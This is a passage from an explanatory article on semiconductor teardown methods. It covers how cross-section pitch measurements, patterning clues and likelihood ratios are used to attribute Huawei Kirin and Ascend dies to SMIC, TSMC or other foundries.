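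Fins and gates cross at right angles, so no single vertical cut shows the spacing of both. A cut along the gates, which Ahmad and Wagner call a fin-cut, slices through the fins and shows them end-on. A gate-cut runs along the fins and shows the gates end-on. The wiring layers alternate between the same two directions. On the Kirin 9030, M0 and M2 run parallel to the fins, and M1 and M3 run parallel to the gates.

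| Dimension | What it measures | Direction of the cut | SMIC N+3, in the Kirin 9030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | From one fin to the next in the same transistor | Along the gates | 30–32 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch (CGP) | From one gate to the next, with room for a contact | Along the fins | 57 nm |
| Cell height | The height of one row of logic | Along the gates | 228 nm |
| M0 and M2 pitch | From one wire to the next in that layer | Along the gates | 32.5 nm and 40 nm |
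| M1 and M3 pitch | The same | Along the fins | 38 nm and 44 nm |
| SRAM bitcell area | The area of the circuit that stores one bit | Both | 0.0463 µm² (eight-transistor cell) |

SRAM is the fast memory built into a processor. Finding the area of its bitcell takes both cuts, one to measure the height and one to measure the width. Ahmad and Wagner measured a height of 406 nm. Dividing the published area by that height gives a width of 114 nm, exactly two gate pitches.

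For the STEEL teardown, the team took slices from all three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030. One of the images is 321.4 nm wide, which leaves room for five full intervals between gates 57 nm apart. Measuring across all five gives a more accurate pitch than measuring one. If the analyst misplaces each end of the 285 nm span by 1 nm, the pitch is off by at most 0.4 nm, compared with 2 nm for a single interval.

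Analysts can then check the measurements against each other. Dividing the 228 nm cell height by the 40 nm M2 pitch gives 5.7, the number of wiring tracks per row that Ahmad and Wagner report. The 57 nm gate pitch and 38 nm M1 pitch are in an exact 3:2 ratio. Designers prefer simple ratios because the layout then repeats neatly. An M1 reading of 41 nm would not have fit this ratio, which would have given the team a reason to recheck the measurement.

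### What the spacing shows about patterning

Line spacing also contains clues about how the foundry printed the lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type, can print lines about 76 nm apart in one exposure. For closer lines, a foundry can use self-aligned double patterning:

1. It prints temporary lines, called mandrels.
2. It coats them evenly with a thin film.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it on the sides of each mandrel.
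4. It removes the mandrels, so that two thin lines stand where there was one.

This halves the pitch, to about 38 nm at best. Doing it twice, which is quadruple patterning, halves it again.

Small errors in the process create a visible repeating pattern in the spacing. In double patterning, if the mandrels are slightly too wide, the gaps they leave behind are wider than the gaps between them, so the spacing alternates between wide and narrow while the average pitch stays the same. In quadruple patterning, the pattern repeats every four gaps, two of which tend to be equal, according to *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology*. The widths of the finished wires can vary in a similar way.

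On SMIC N+3, the M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is too small for one round of doubling with DUV. The narrow M0 wires also alternate in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, which Ahmad and Wagner describe as a coarse reading of a four-part pattern. Both observations fit quadruple patterning. The M1 and M2 pitches, 38 and 40 nm, fit double patterning.

The fins were harder to interpret. Each transistor has two fins about 32 nm apart, and the distance from one pair to the next alternates between 78 and 88 nm. The team first considered mandrels with two different spacings, which would be unusual and complicated. After including the fin pattern from the memory, they proposed a simpler explanation, in which mandrels 128 nm apart are quadrupled into a 32 nm grid. This interpretation fits only approximately, because the larger distances on a perfectly even grid would be 64 or 96 nm, so it is less certain than the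 pitches themselves.

Ahmad and Wagner distinguished double from quadruple patterning but declined to say which layers, if any, a foundry had printed with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength allows finer lines in one exposure. TSMC uses EUV in N6, and the teardown's N6 sample has several wiring layers with pitches of about 40 nm. A foundry could produce that spacing with a single EUV exposure or with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and double patterning. After the foundry etches the lines and fills them with copper, the cross-section contains no direct trace of the wavelength. Uneven spacing suggests multiple patterning, but even spacing is weak evidence of a single exposure because a well-controlled double-patterning process can be very regular.

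Their statement that SMIC works without EUV therefore depends partly on knowing which machines SMIC can buy. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further by giving a complete set of masks and the patterning technology used at each layer. To judge those assignments, a reader needs to know what evidence besides the pitch supports each one.

### Calculating transistor density

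Transistor density combines several dimensions into one number, usually given in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The common formula uses two standard circuits, a two-input NAND gate and a scan flip-flop. The NAND gate is a tiny logic circuit with four transistors. The scan flip-flop is a larger circuit that stores a bit and lets engineers test the chip.

**Density = 0.6 × (transistors in the NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the scan flip-flop ÷ its area)**

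Mark Bohr, an engineer at Intel, promoted this formula as a replacement for misleading node names. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, he wrote that the weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs, and that reverse-engineering firms can readily check a company's figure. He recommended reporting SRAM cell size separately because the amount of memory varies so much between chips.

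The formula reflects density changes that do not alter the gate pitch. Neighbouring cells need a break between them for electrical isolation. SemiWiki reported that Intel increased density by about 20 per cent on its 10 nm process by using one dummy gate for this break instead of two. On N+3, where the break takes up one gate pitch, a NAND gate would normally be three gate pitches wide, with an area of 3 × 57 nm × 228 nm, or about 0.039 µm². This gives 103 million transistors per mm² for that cell. With a double break, the cell would be four pitches wide and the density would fall to 77 million per mm², with the same gate pitch and cell height.

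If two processes use the same kind of break and similar cell designs, there is a shortcut. Each cell is the same number of gate pitches wide in both, so density changes in inverse proportion to gate pitch multiplied by cell height. Ahmad and Wagner give TSMC N6 a density of 107.7 million transistors per mm², with a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm. For SMIC N+3:

**107.7 × (57 × 240) ÷ (57 × 228) = 113.4 million transistors per mm²**

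This matches the published figure for N+3. The match confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, since the published figure may come from the same assumption about cell widths. The measurement also isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place. If the true cell height were 230 nm, the density would be 112.4 million. The 5 per cent gap between the two processes is more reliable because it corresponds to a 12 nm difference in cell height, which a careful measurement should easily detect.

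The result describes tightly packed logic in the measured type of cell, not the whole chip, which also contains memory, input and output circuits, and space left for wiring.

### How measurements go wrong

Most errors come from looking at too little of the die. Because they made so few cuts through the fins, Ahmad and Wagner trust their comparison between N+3 and N6 more than the absolute numbers. They found only one logic library, or set of standard cells, in the Kirin 9030, but another could exist in a block they did not cut. Rows in the faster version of TSMC's N7 are a quarter taller than in the dense version, so two accurate measurements of row height on the same die could differ by that much.

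Sparse wiring can inflate a pitch measurement. The team found an M2 pitch of about 43 nm on their N6 chip, although the process has a pitch of 40 nm. They think the wires in that spot were probably not packed as closely as the rules allow. A tilted cut would also stretch the spacing, but turning 40 nm into 43 nm would take a tilt of more than 20 degrees, and the cell height measured in the same direction was the expected 240 nm. The remedy is to look for the smallest spacing that repeats over several wires in a crowded area, rather than averaging across gaps.

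The fins on the N6 chip were consistently 34 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner note that sources generally list 33 nm for the dense version of N7, and that N6 did not shrink N7's pitches. WikiChip's figure for N7 is 30 nm. The team did not investigate further, leaving the discrepancy unexplained. A laboratory with its own reference chip could compare measurements directly instead of having to decide which published figure to believe.

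While looking for other logic libraries in the graphics processor, the team made a cut that showed rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which looked like an unusual type of logic. EDS showed that the cut had missed the logic and landed on the memory beside it. If the team had used the memory's 406 nm height as a logic cell height, the shortcut above would have given a density of about 64 million, just over half the correct figure.

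Errors can also occur after the microscope work. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that one of the Kirin 9030's caches reaches 66 per cent of its theoretical maximum density, but they count a megabit as 1,000,000 bits for the maximum and as 1,048,576 bits for the cache. Using the same unit for both gives just under 70 per cent.

### Why each die in a stack needs its own measurements

Every calculation so far has assumed one layer of transistors, but Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in phones in autumn 2026, has two. *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that photographs by Kurnal show two dies, each measuring 11.13 × 10.84 mm, or about 120.65 mm². One die sits on top of the other, and copper pads join their wiring directly.

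The two dies in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro appear to come from different processes. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. The analysis assigns the computing die to SMIC N+3 and the die with the cache and input-output circuits to the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. 凤凰网 reports the same assignment from a social media user who studied the die photographs, but that reading is weaker evidence than a cross-section.

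A laboratory that cut only the upper die might report an N+3 processor and miss the N+2 die below it. Stacks can also combine dies from different foundries, so identifying the maker of one doesn't identify the maker of the other. Bùi reports that each major block spans both dies, with most of the main core's execution units on the upper one and its caches directly below, so comparing the core's size with that of an earlier chip's core requires photographs of both dies.

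Stacking also changes what density means. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims a 55 per cent increase "at the same process node". In Huawei's figures, "equivalent" density rose from about 155 million transistors per mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers above a given area. Divided between two dies, that is 119 million per mm² in each layer, which is lower than Huawei's figure for the single-layer chip. The increase is therefore not evidence that SMIC has made its transistors smaller.

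Huawei's starting figure is not comparable with results from the standard formula either. Its 155 million for the 9030 Pro, before any stacking, is 37 per cent above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner give for the process. Anyone who compared Huawei's 238 million with a foundry's ordinary density would greatly overestimate the process.

The same difficulty arises with AI hardware. AMD's MI350X accelerator stacks its computing dies on other active dies that handle cache and communication. For such a chip, a laboratory has to photograph each die, cut each in both directions, and report the results separately.

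## Naming the foundry from the measurements

A laboratory names the foundry by finding the entry in its reference library that best matches the measurements and working out how much worse the other entries fit. The result depends on which chips the library contains and how many of the matching features are independent evidence.

### Building the library

Each entry should start with a chip whose manufacturer is undisputed. For TSMC N6, Ahmad and Wagner used the Helio G99, a budget phone processor from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, and cut it in the same directions as the Kirin 9030. If their microscope makes every distance look slightly too long, it does so for both chips, so the relative difference between them stays the same.

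One process can need several entries in an analyst's reference data. WikiChip lists three sets of standard cells for N7. Besides the dense and fast sets, TSMC originally offered one with a 57 nm gate pitch and rows 360 nm high. TSMC later dropped it, but some early designs kept using it. An analyst with only the dense set on file might conclude that a die using the dropped set was not made on N7.

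The upper wiring is a poor guide to the foundry because it varies a lot with the design. On the Helio G99, the pitch reaches 850 nm by M9, while on the Kirin 9030 it is still 148 nm at M11. The process and the cell library largely determine the lower layers, so those layers are better evidence.

SMIC's processes are harder to document than TSMC's. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) notes that no official SMIC roadmap mentioned the processes observers were proposing for the Kirin 9030. Laboratories have had to build their SMIC entries from chips they had attributed to SMIC themselves, so an early mistake could carry over into later attributions.

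### Five processes side by side

The table below covers the dense version of each process. Most figures come from WikiChip and from Ahmad and Wagner. The row on diffusion breaks, the gaps that isolate neighbouring cells, also draws on *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022). An asterisk marks a value calculated from a stated percentage change or inferred from a related process, and a dash marks a value missing from all three sources.

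| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N7 | TSMC N7+ | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 nm | 30 or 33 nm | – | 34 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch | 63 nm* | 57 nm | 57 nm | – | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | – | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm* | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | – | 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm* | 38 nm | 40 or 57* nm | – | 57 nm* |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm* | 40 nm | 40 nm | – | 40 nm |
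| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | 40 nm | – | 40 nm |
| M1 lines to gates | 3:2 | 3:2 | 1:1* | 3:2 | 1:1 |
| M0 tracks between power rails | 4 | 5 | – | – | 4 |
| Gate contact | – | Over the active transistor | – | – | Off to the side |
| Diffusion break | – | Single | Double | Single | Single |

Most of the figures in the N+2 column were calculated by division. Ahmad and Wagner say that N+3's gate pitch of 57 nm is 9.5 per cent smaller than N+2's, so N+2's is 57 ÷ 0.905, or 63 nm. The same calculation gives N+2 an M1 pitch of 42 nm. The ratio of these two pitches is 3:2, which matches the ratio the article separately reports for N+2. Because the percentages are rounded, the calculated values are uncertain by about half a nanometre.

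Published figures for N7 differ on the M1 pitch as well as the fin pitch. WikiChip gives an M1 pitch of 40 nm, while Ahmad and Wagner's figures imply 57 nm, since they give N6's M1 lines the same spacing as its gates and N6 kept N7's pitches. Both could be right. WikiChip's figure comes from a table of design rules, which set the tightest spacing TSMC allows, and the standard cells may use a looser spacing so that the wires line up with the gates.

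N7 and N6 are nearly impossible to tell apart by pitch. The diffusion break is more useful, because the gap between neighbouring cells is two gate pitches wide in N7 and only one in N6. This probably explains most of the difference in density between N7 (91.2 million transistors per mm², according to WikiChip) and N6 (107.7 million, according to Ahmad and Wagner), which have the same gate pitch and cell height.

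### Putting numbers on a match

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a measurement favours one candidate over another:

**Likelihood ratio = probability of the measurement if the die is N+3 ÷ probability of the same measurement if the die is N6**

An analyst multiplies the odds before the measurement by this ratio to get the odds after it. If the odds start even, a ratio of 200 makes them 200 to 1 in favour of N+3.

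Suppose an unknown die has a gate pitch of 57 nm. Both candidate processes have that pitch, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and measuring the pitch, even with a better microscope, doesn't change the odds between them.

Counting the M1 lines is much more informative. Across 12 gates, N+3 has 18 lines (a 3:2 ratio) and N6 has 12 (1:1). The count does not depend on the scale of the image, but an analyst could still cut through the wrong block or misidentify the layer. If such errors spoil 1 per cent of results, and a spoiled result is equally likely to show either ratio, an N+3 die will show 3:2 in 99.5 per cent of cases and an N6 die in 0.5 per cent. A 3:2 result therefore favours N+3 with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

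The count distinguishes N+3 from N6 but not from N7+, which also has three M1 lines for every two gates. N7+ is a serious candidate for a Huawei chip, because Ahmad and Wagner say that Huawei was the only customer on that process. Intel's 10 nm family and Samsung's SF4 and SF3 families also use the 3:2 ratio. Density doesn't help much either. WikiChip reports that N7+ is about 1.2 times as dense as N7, which works out at roughly 109 million transistors per mm², between N6 and N+3.

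The likelihood ratio for a pitch depends on the gap between the candidates' pitches relative to the measurement error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 nm, and the reading equals N+3's value, the ratio is e^(d²/4.5), where d is the gap in nanometres. The ratios below are capped at 200 because the chance of a blunder limits how much any one feature can prove.

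| Reading from the unknown die | N+3 against N6 | N+3 against N+2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch, 57 nm | 1 | 200 |
| M0 pitch, 32.5 nm | 200 | 200 |
| M1 lines to gates, 3:2 | 200 | 1 |
| M2 pitch, 40 nm | 1 | 2.4 |
| M3 pitch, 44 nm | 35 | 1 |

Of N+2 and N6, the gate pitch rules out only N+2 and the M1 count rules out only N6. The M0 pitch distinguishes N+3 from both, but Intel's 18A process supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, so an analyst would need other features to exclude Intel. To add a column for N7+, a laboratory would have to measure an N7+ chip, and older Huawei products are the obvious place to look for one.

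The starting odds matter too. An analyst might reasonably have expected any new Huawei chip after 2020 to come from SMIC, and would have been wrong about the Ascend 910B. Good measurements can overcome bad starting odds. If an analyst starts at 50 to 1 in favour of SMIC and then finds evidence favouring TSMC by 10,000 to 1, the final odds are 200 to 1 in favour of TSMC.

### Features that rise and fall together

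Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all the matching features is valid only if the features are independent once the process is known, and many of them are not.

SMIC reduced the gate pitch, cell height and M1 pitch by the same 9.5 per cent between N+2 and N+3. If a microscope's scale reads 9.5 per cent low, an N+2 die will therefore show N+3's values for all three. If there is a 1 in 200 chance of such an error, three matches with N+3 together favour N+3 over N+2 by at most 200 to 1. An analyst who counted each match as independent evidence at 200 to 1 would multiply them and wrongly get 8 million to 1.

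Small errors in a microscope's scale are more of a worry than large ones, which would be unusual in a well-calibrated instrument. A scale that read 5 per cent low would make TSMC's 240 nm cell height look like SMIC's 228 nm. An analyst can check the scale against the rows of silicon atoms in a good TEM image, because their spacing is known very accurately.

The analyst can also compare two features that shrank by different amounts. M3 pitch is 44 nm on both SMIC processes, but gate pitch shrank, so the ratio of M3 pitch to gate pitch rose from 0.70 on N+2 to 0.77 on N+3. Both features appear in the same cut, so a scale error changes them by the same proportion and doesn't affect the ratio.

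Some measurements can be calculated from others, so they add no evidence. The M1 pitch, the gate pitch and the ratio between them count as only two pieces of evidence, because any two determine the third. The same is true of the cell height, the M2 pitch and the number of M2 tracks in a cell row.

Foundries' processes also resemble one another because they face the same physical limits. According to WikiChip, TSMC kept N7's smallest wire pitch at 40 nm to stay within double patterning. Any foundry with the same type of lithography machine has a reason to stop near 40 nm, so that pitch is weak evidence of which one made the chip. A choice that physical limits don't force, such as three M1 lines for every two gates, is better evidence because competitors chose differently.

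### The MinerVa bitcoin chip

The first SMIC chip that TechInsights described as 7 nm was a small processor for mining bitcoin. According to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, published in July 2022, TechInsights had bought it on the open market. The die measured 19.3 mm², and a mining machine used 360 of them. MinerVa, which sold the machines, said the chip had been in production since July 2021, but SMIC had not announced a 7 nm process.

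TechInsights was cautious at first. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* says that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" and that the chip "may be leading to a true 7nm process" with scaled-down logic and memory cells. The caution about memory was sensible, because a mining chip repeats one calculation and needs very little memory. A mining chip is also an undemanding test of a new process. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports TechInsights' view that mining is less sensitive to manufacturing variation.

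TechInsights' firmer follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, reports "many similarities" between the SMIC process and TSMC's 7 nm process, but reserves the details for subscribers. The title goes too far, since the article refers only to restrictions on the most advanced equipment. SemiAnalysis had pointed out that SMIC could use almost all of its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm, and that the US government had freely licensed equipment exports. A cross-section of the chip also would not show who built the equipment.

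One of the two disputes that followed was about whether the process should be called "7 nm". By pitch alone, it was a 10 nm process. Its fin pitch was larger than that of TSMC's 10 nm process, and its gate and M2 pitches were the same, according to Jones, a semiconductor analyst who had seen the measurements. Jones did not publish the exact values, which were reserved for TechInsights' customers.

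TechInsights instead classified it by the size of its standard cells. In a passage Clarke quotes, the company argued that the cells' height and width put SMIC in the same group as Intel, TSMC and Samsung at 7 nm. Clarke objected that TechInsights' open documents did not mention the M1 pitch, which he considers a key parameter of a process.

Jones sided mostly with TechInsights. TSMC's 10 nm cells were 8.25 wiring tracks high and Samsung's were 8.75, but SMIC's were only 6, which TSMC had reached at 7 nm and Samsung not until 5 nm. SMIC also saved space by using a single diffusion break. Together, these gave a density of 89 million transistors per mm² despite the loose pitches, close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7 nm processes. Jones called it a 7 nm "class" process, which seems right if the name is meant to indicate density. He suspected that SMIC had kept the gates far apart because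 it was still struggling to get acceptable performance at a tighter spacing.

Some of the figures that Jones withheld can be estimated from these comparisons. WikiChip lists N7's finest wire pitch as 0.95 times that of TSMC's 10 nm process, which makes the older pitch about 42 nm. If SMIC's M2 pitch was also 42 nm, a six-track cell would be about 252 nm high. Ahmad and Wagner give the same height for N+2, although the MinerVa process is now generally called N+1. SMIC's first two 7 nm processes may therefore be hard to tell apart by these dimensions. The names were also confused from the start, and SemiAnalysis called the MinerVa process N+2 in 2022.

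The other dispute was over whether SMIC had copied TSMC. The same SemiAnalysis article said initial images suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". Jones replied that SMIC might have adopted some elements but that the processes differed in many ways. All the pitches were looser than TSMC's, and the single diffusion break was more advanced than anything in TSMC's first 7 nm process.

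Jones has the better argument against an exact copy, because a copy would have had TSMC's pitches. But his evidence does not settle whether SMIC used TSMC's knowledge, because engineers who know how a rival solved a problem can apply the solution at different dimensions. Only documents or witnesses would show whether SMIC's engineers did this. SemiAnalysis lists the hiring of TSMC staff among the reasons for SMIC's progress, which is compatible with the emphasis in TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* on how long SMIC had been working on 7 nm.

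The differences matter more than the similarities for attribution because they can distinguish SMIC's dies from TSMC's. But in its two announcements, TechInsights explained in much more detail why the process was 7 nm than why SMIC was the foundry. TechInsights called this the most advanced SMIC technology it had seen, so its library cannot have held an older example of the process. It could have identified SMIC from features inherited from the company's 14 nm process, from marks, or from information from outside the laboratory, but it did not say which in the announcements.

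### Three Huawei processors

TechInsights disclosed a little more about the Kirin 9000S in September 2023, after a first analysis that took 24 hours. The die measured 107 mm², against 105 mm² for the earlier Kirin 9000. The team used "various identifying features on the die" to conclude that SMIC had made it. The features were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those TechInsights had seen at 5 nm. Further measurements of the gates, fins and lower wiring pointed to a 7 nm process.

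The critical dimensions helped to identify the node, but the stated grounds for naming the foundry were features that TechInsights did not describe. They might have included the format of the mask codes, the protective ring at the die's edge, or the shapes of the dummy metal that foundries put in empty areas to keep each layer flat. Such details can be excellent evidence because they often follow a foundry's habits rather than a customer's design. An outsider cannot judge how distinctive the features were without knowing which ones TechInsights used. The die area is almost no help in naming the foundry, since any foundry can make a die of 107 mm².

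Ahmad and Wagner's later figures allow a partial check. They imply a gate pitch of 63 nm for SMIC's N+2, only 1 nm less than in the fast version of TSMC's N7. Someone who measured only gate pitch could easily confuse the two processes, but their row heights are clearly different, at 252 nm for N+2 and 300 nm for the fast N7.

Huawei launched a folding laptop, the MateBook Fold, in May 2025, and many people expected its processor, the Kirin X90, to be made on a new SMIC process equivalent to 5 nm. In June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was made on SMIC's 7 nm N+2 process. The free article gives no measurements, so readers could rely only on TechInsights' reputation.

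TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet run a 5 nm-equivalent process at scale. This inference was less well supported than the attribution, because one laptop shows only which process Huawei chose for that laptop. Huawei might have chosen an older process because of cost, capacity or when it finished the design. Five months later, it began selling phones with N+3 processors.

The attribution was still correct, and so was part of the inference, because N+3 turned out not to be a 5 nm-class process. In June 2025 TechInsights still used the label "5nm (N+3)", which had come into use before anyone had published measurements of the process. After examining the Kirin 9030 that December, it described N+3 as an evolution of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

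TechInsights said that "structural and dimensional analysis" confirmed N+3 for the Kirin 9030, but again gave the figures only to subscribers. Ahmad and Wagner published their own figures six months later. Their density for N+3 is about 18 per cent below 137.8 million transistors per mm², the density they consider on a par with TSMC N5. This supports TechInsights' comparison.

The measurements also make the case for SMIC much easier to follow. The M0 pitch, the M1 count and the position of the gate contacts all differ from those of TSMC N6. The chip shares several features with SMIC's N+2, including the 3:2 ratio, the 44 nm M3 pitch, and the pitches of the two thickest wiring layers, 1,920 and 4,600 nm. Upper layers are weak evidence on their own because designers vary them, but here they add a little to a pattern that looks like SMIC revising its own process.

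The public can therefore check the Kirin 9030 attribution better than the other three. The evidence for the others may be just as good, but most of it is in subscriber-only reports. Using continuity with N+2 to identify the foundry also depends on the earlier conclusion that N+2 is SMIC's process.

### From the process to the plant

Pitches identify a process and, if only one company runs it, a foundry, but telling its plants apart takes electrical measurements.

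In *Techniques for foundry identification*, Wendt, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2014) used a logic-solving algorithm to extract two properties of many transistors on a chip: the length of the channel through which current flows, and the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on. They then applied statistical tests such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This test can detect a difference between two chips whose transistors have the same average threshold voltage but a different spread.

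Ahmadi and colleagues argued that such general methods miss how a plant's peculiarities affect each design differently. They built a test specifically for one chip, a radio transceiver that Texas Instruments made in two plants with 65 nm technology. They used a machine-learning model to classify whether a chip came from the approved plant, based on its electrical test measurements. This is a narrower question than which plant made the chip, and it suits a buyer who wants to detect chips that didn't come from an approved supplier. The researchers report that the method worked on two large industrial datasets.

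The experiment is more realistic than Helinski and colleagues' because it used a commercial product rather than a purpose-built test chip, but both teams had known chips from both plants. Helinski and colleagues warn that identifying a plant might be harder without first characterising a large number of plants. They also acknowledge that their result could be due to chance, since they had only three production lots, and might not carry over to newer technologies. Newer processes vary more, which should help identification, but plants increasingly buy their machines from the same few suppliers, which could make their output more alike.

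An AI chip's designer and foundry are best placed to use these methods, since they may have test data from thousands of chips and know where each wafer came from.

### When two foundries run the same process

Licensing can also put the same process in more than one foundry. GlobalFoundries licensed Samsung's 14 nm process in 2014, so a die with that process's dimensions could have come from either company. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner wrote that SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Huali Microelectronics (HLMC), the Hua Hong group's contract chipmaker, at the Chinese government's direction rather than by choice. They do not name a source.

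If Huali reproduces SMIC's N+2 process exactly, any measured pitch will be equally likely on a die from either foundry. The measurements will still exclude TSMC, but the odds between SMIC and Huali will depend on other information. If SMIC makes 20 N+2 wafers for every one that Huali makes, an N+2 die of unknown origin is 20 times as likely to come from SMIC, unless the customer or date suggests otherwise.

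Other reporting makes a transfer plausible without confirming it. In March 2026, Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, a Reuters story, reported that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai, where development had begun in 2025. Three sources said Huawei was working with Huali on the technology, and two said Huali planned capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Another source said Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was already using the line for a prototype. Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had acquired the process, and the companies did not respond to its questions. In *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, heise online considered it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process.

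The US government appears to have taken the project seriously. DIGITIMES reported in May that the Commerce Department had sent several major chip equipment makers "is-informed" letters about Hua Hong's 7 nm technology. Such letters notify a company that particular exports need a licence.

There are fewer signs of commercial production. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. In September, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reported that Hua Hong Grace, another company in the group, had completed the share issue for its purchase of about 97.5 per cent of Huali. The deal changes who owns Huali but doesn't show that its 7 nm line has reached volume production. By early December 2026, the evidence for the licence still came from SemiAnalysis's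 report, and Huali's year-end target was weeks away.

This problem does not affect the older attributions. Huali had not begun developing its process when Huawei released the Kirin 9000S in 2023, and was still developing it when the X90 and the 9030 appeared in 2025. SMIC also much more likely made the N+2 and N+3 dies reported in the Kirin 9050 Pro, because that chip went on sale before Huali's target date.

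If a laboratory finds N+2 dimensions in a later chip, such as a 2027 AI processor, it should report "SMIC's N+2 process" and treat "made by SMIC" as a separate claim. It may still be able to tell SMIC's chips from Huali's, because Huali has support from Chinese equipment suppliers such as SiCarrier, and different machines can leave different sidewall angles, film thicknesses or traces of material. The laboratory would first need a chip known to be from Huali for comparison. Biren's processor could serve as that reference if Biren confirmed that Huali made it.

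## Tracing a die to the company that ordered it: the Ascend 910B and Sophgo

Die analysis can identify the foundry that made a chip, but not the customer that ordered it. For most chips this hardly matters, because the company named on the package ordered the die inside. Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor was an exception. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, so the TSMC die that TechInsights found in the processor four years later was either old or from an undisclosed sale. Within three weeks, news outlets reported that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines.

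### The Ascend 910 and its successor

According to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, Huawei's original Ascend 910 was in production in 2019, when Huawei could still order from TSMC. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the process as TSMC's N7+. The sample came from an Atlas 300T accelerator card. The chip's package held a computing die, an input/output die, four memory stacks and two blank pieces that stabilised the assembly.

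The 910B arrived with much less publicity. It appeared in servers as early as 2022, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. China's iFlytek unveiled a server containing it in August 2023, and Baidu ordered more than 1,000 that year. By then TSMC needed a licence to supply Huawei, and SMIC was making the Kirin 9000S on its own 7 nm process. Observers reasonably assumed that SMIC made the 910B as well, as heise online noted.

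Die photographs seemed to fit. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, an undated article, describes pictures by Kurnal, the enthusiast who also photographed the Kirin chips:

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing die | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Area | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| AI cores | 32 | 25 |
| Process named in the article | TSMC N7+ | SMIC N+1 |

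Photographs like these cannot show gate or fin pitches, so the attribution to N+1 must have come from somewhere else. Anton Shilov, who wrote the article, thought that the newer die was so much larger probably because N+1 packed transistors less densely than N7+, and that Huawei was unlikely to have enlarged the cores.

The published densities don't support this. N7+ fits about 109 million transistors into a square millimetre and N+1 about 89 million. If every block on the original die had grown in proportion, the die would have measured 456 × 109 ÷ 89, or about 560 mm², with all 32 cores. The 910B die is 19 per cent larger than that and has seven fewer cores, so Huawei must have enlarged or added something, whichever foundry made it. TSMC could also have produced a die of this size, so the area doesn't identify the foundry. A standard cell in the faster version of N7 takes up about 40 per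 cent more area than in the dense version, because its rows are taller and its gates are farther apart.

### October 2024

TechInsights examined the processor from an Atlas 300T A2, a later card in the same family. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* gives the most specific public account of what it found. The main die came from TSMC's N7HPC process, a variant of N7 for high clock frequencies. The die sat beside several memory stacks on a silicon interposer, a thin slab whose wiring connects them. The packaging closely resembled TSMC's CoWoS, but the analysts suspected a Chinese copy. They ruled out Samsung's and Intel's methods, partly because of the epoxy around the parts.

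Asia Times dates TechInsights' report to 9 October. Bloomberg described the report as non-public two weeks later, so presumably only customers had received it. TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing, according to a source cited by The Japan Times.

The best date for TSMC's own discovery is 11 October, when, according to a Taiwanese official who spoke to the news agency AFP, it found that chips made for a "specific customer" had ended up with Huawei. TSMC halted shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), which carried the AFP story, also quotes Taiwan's economic ministry as saying that there had been no shipments since 11 October. TSMC had not told the ministry who the client was.

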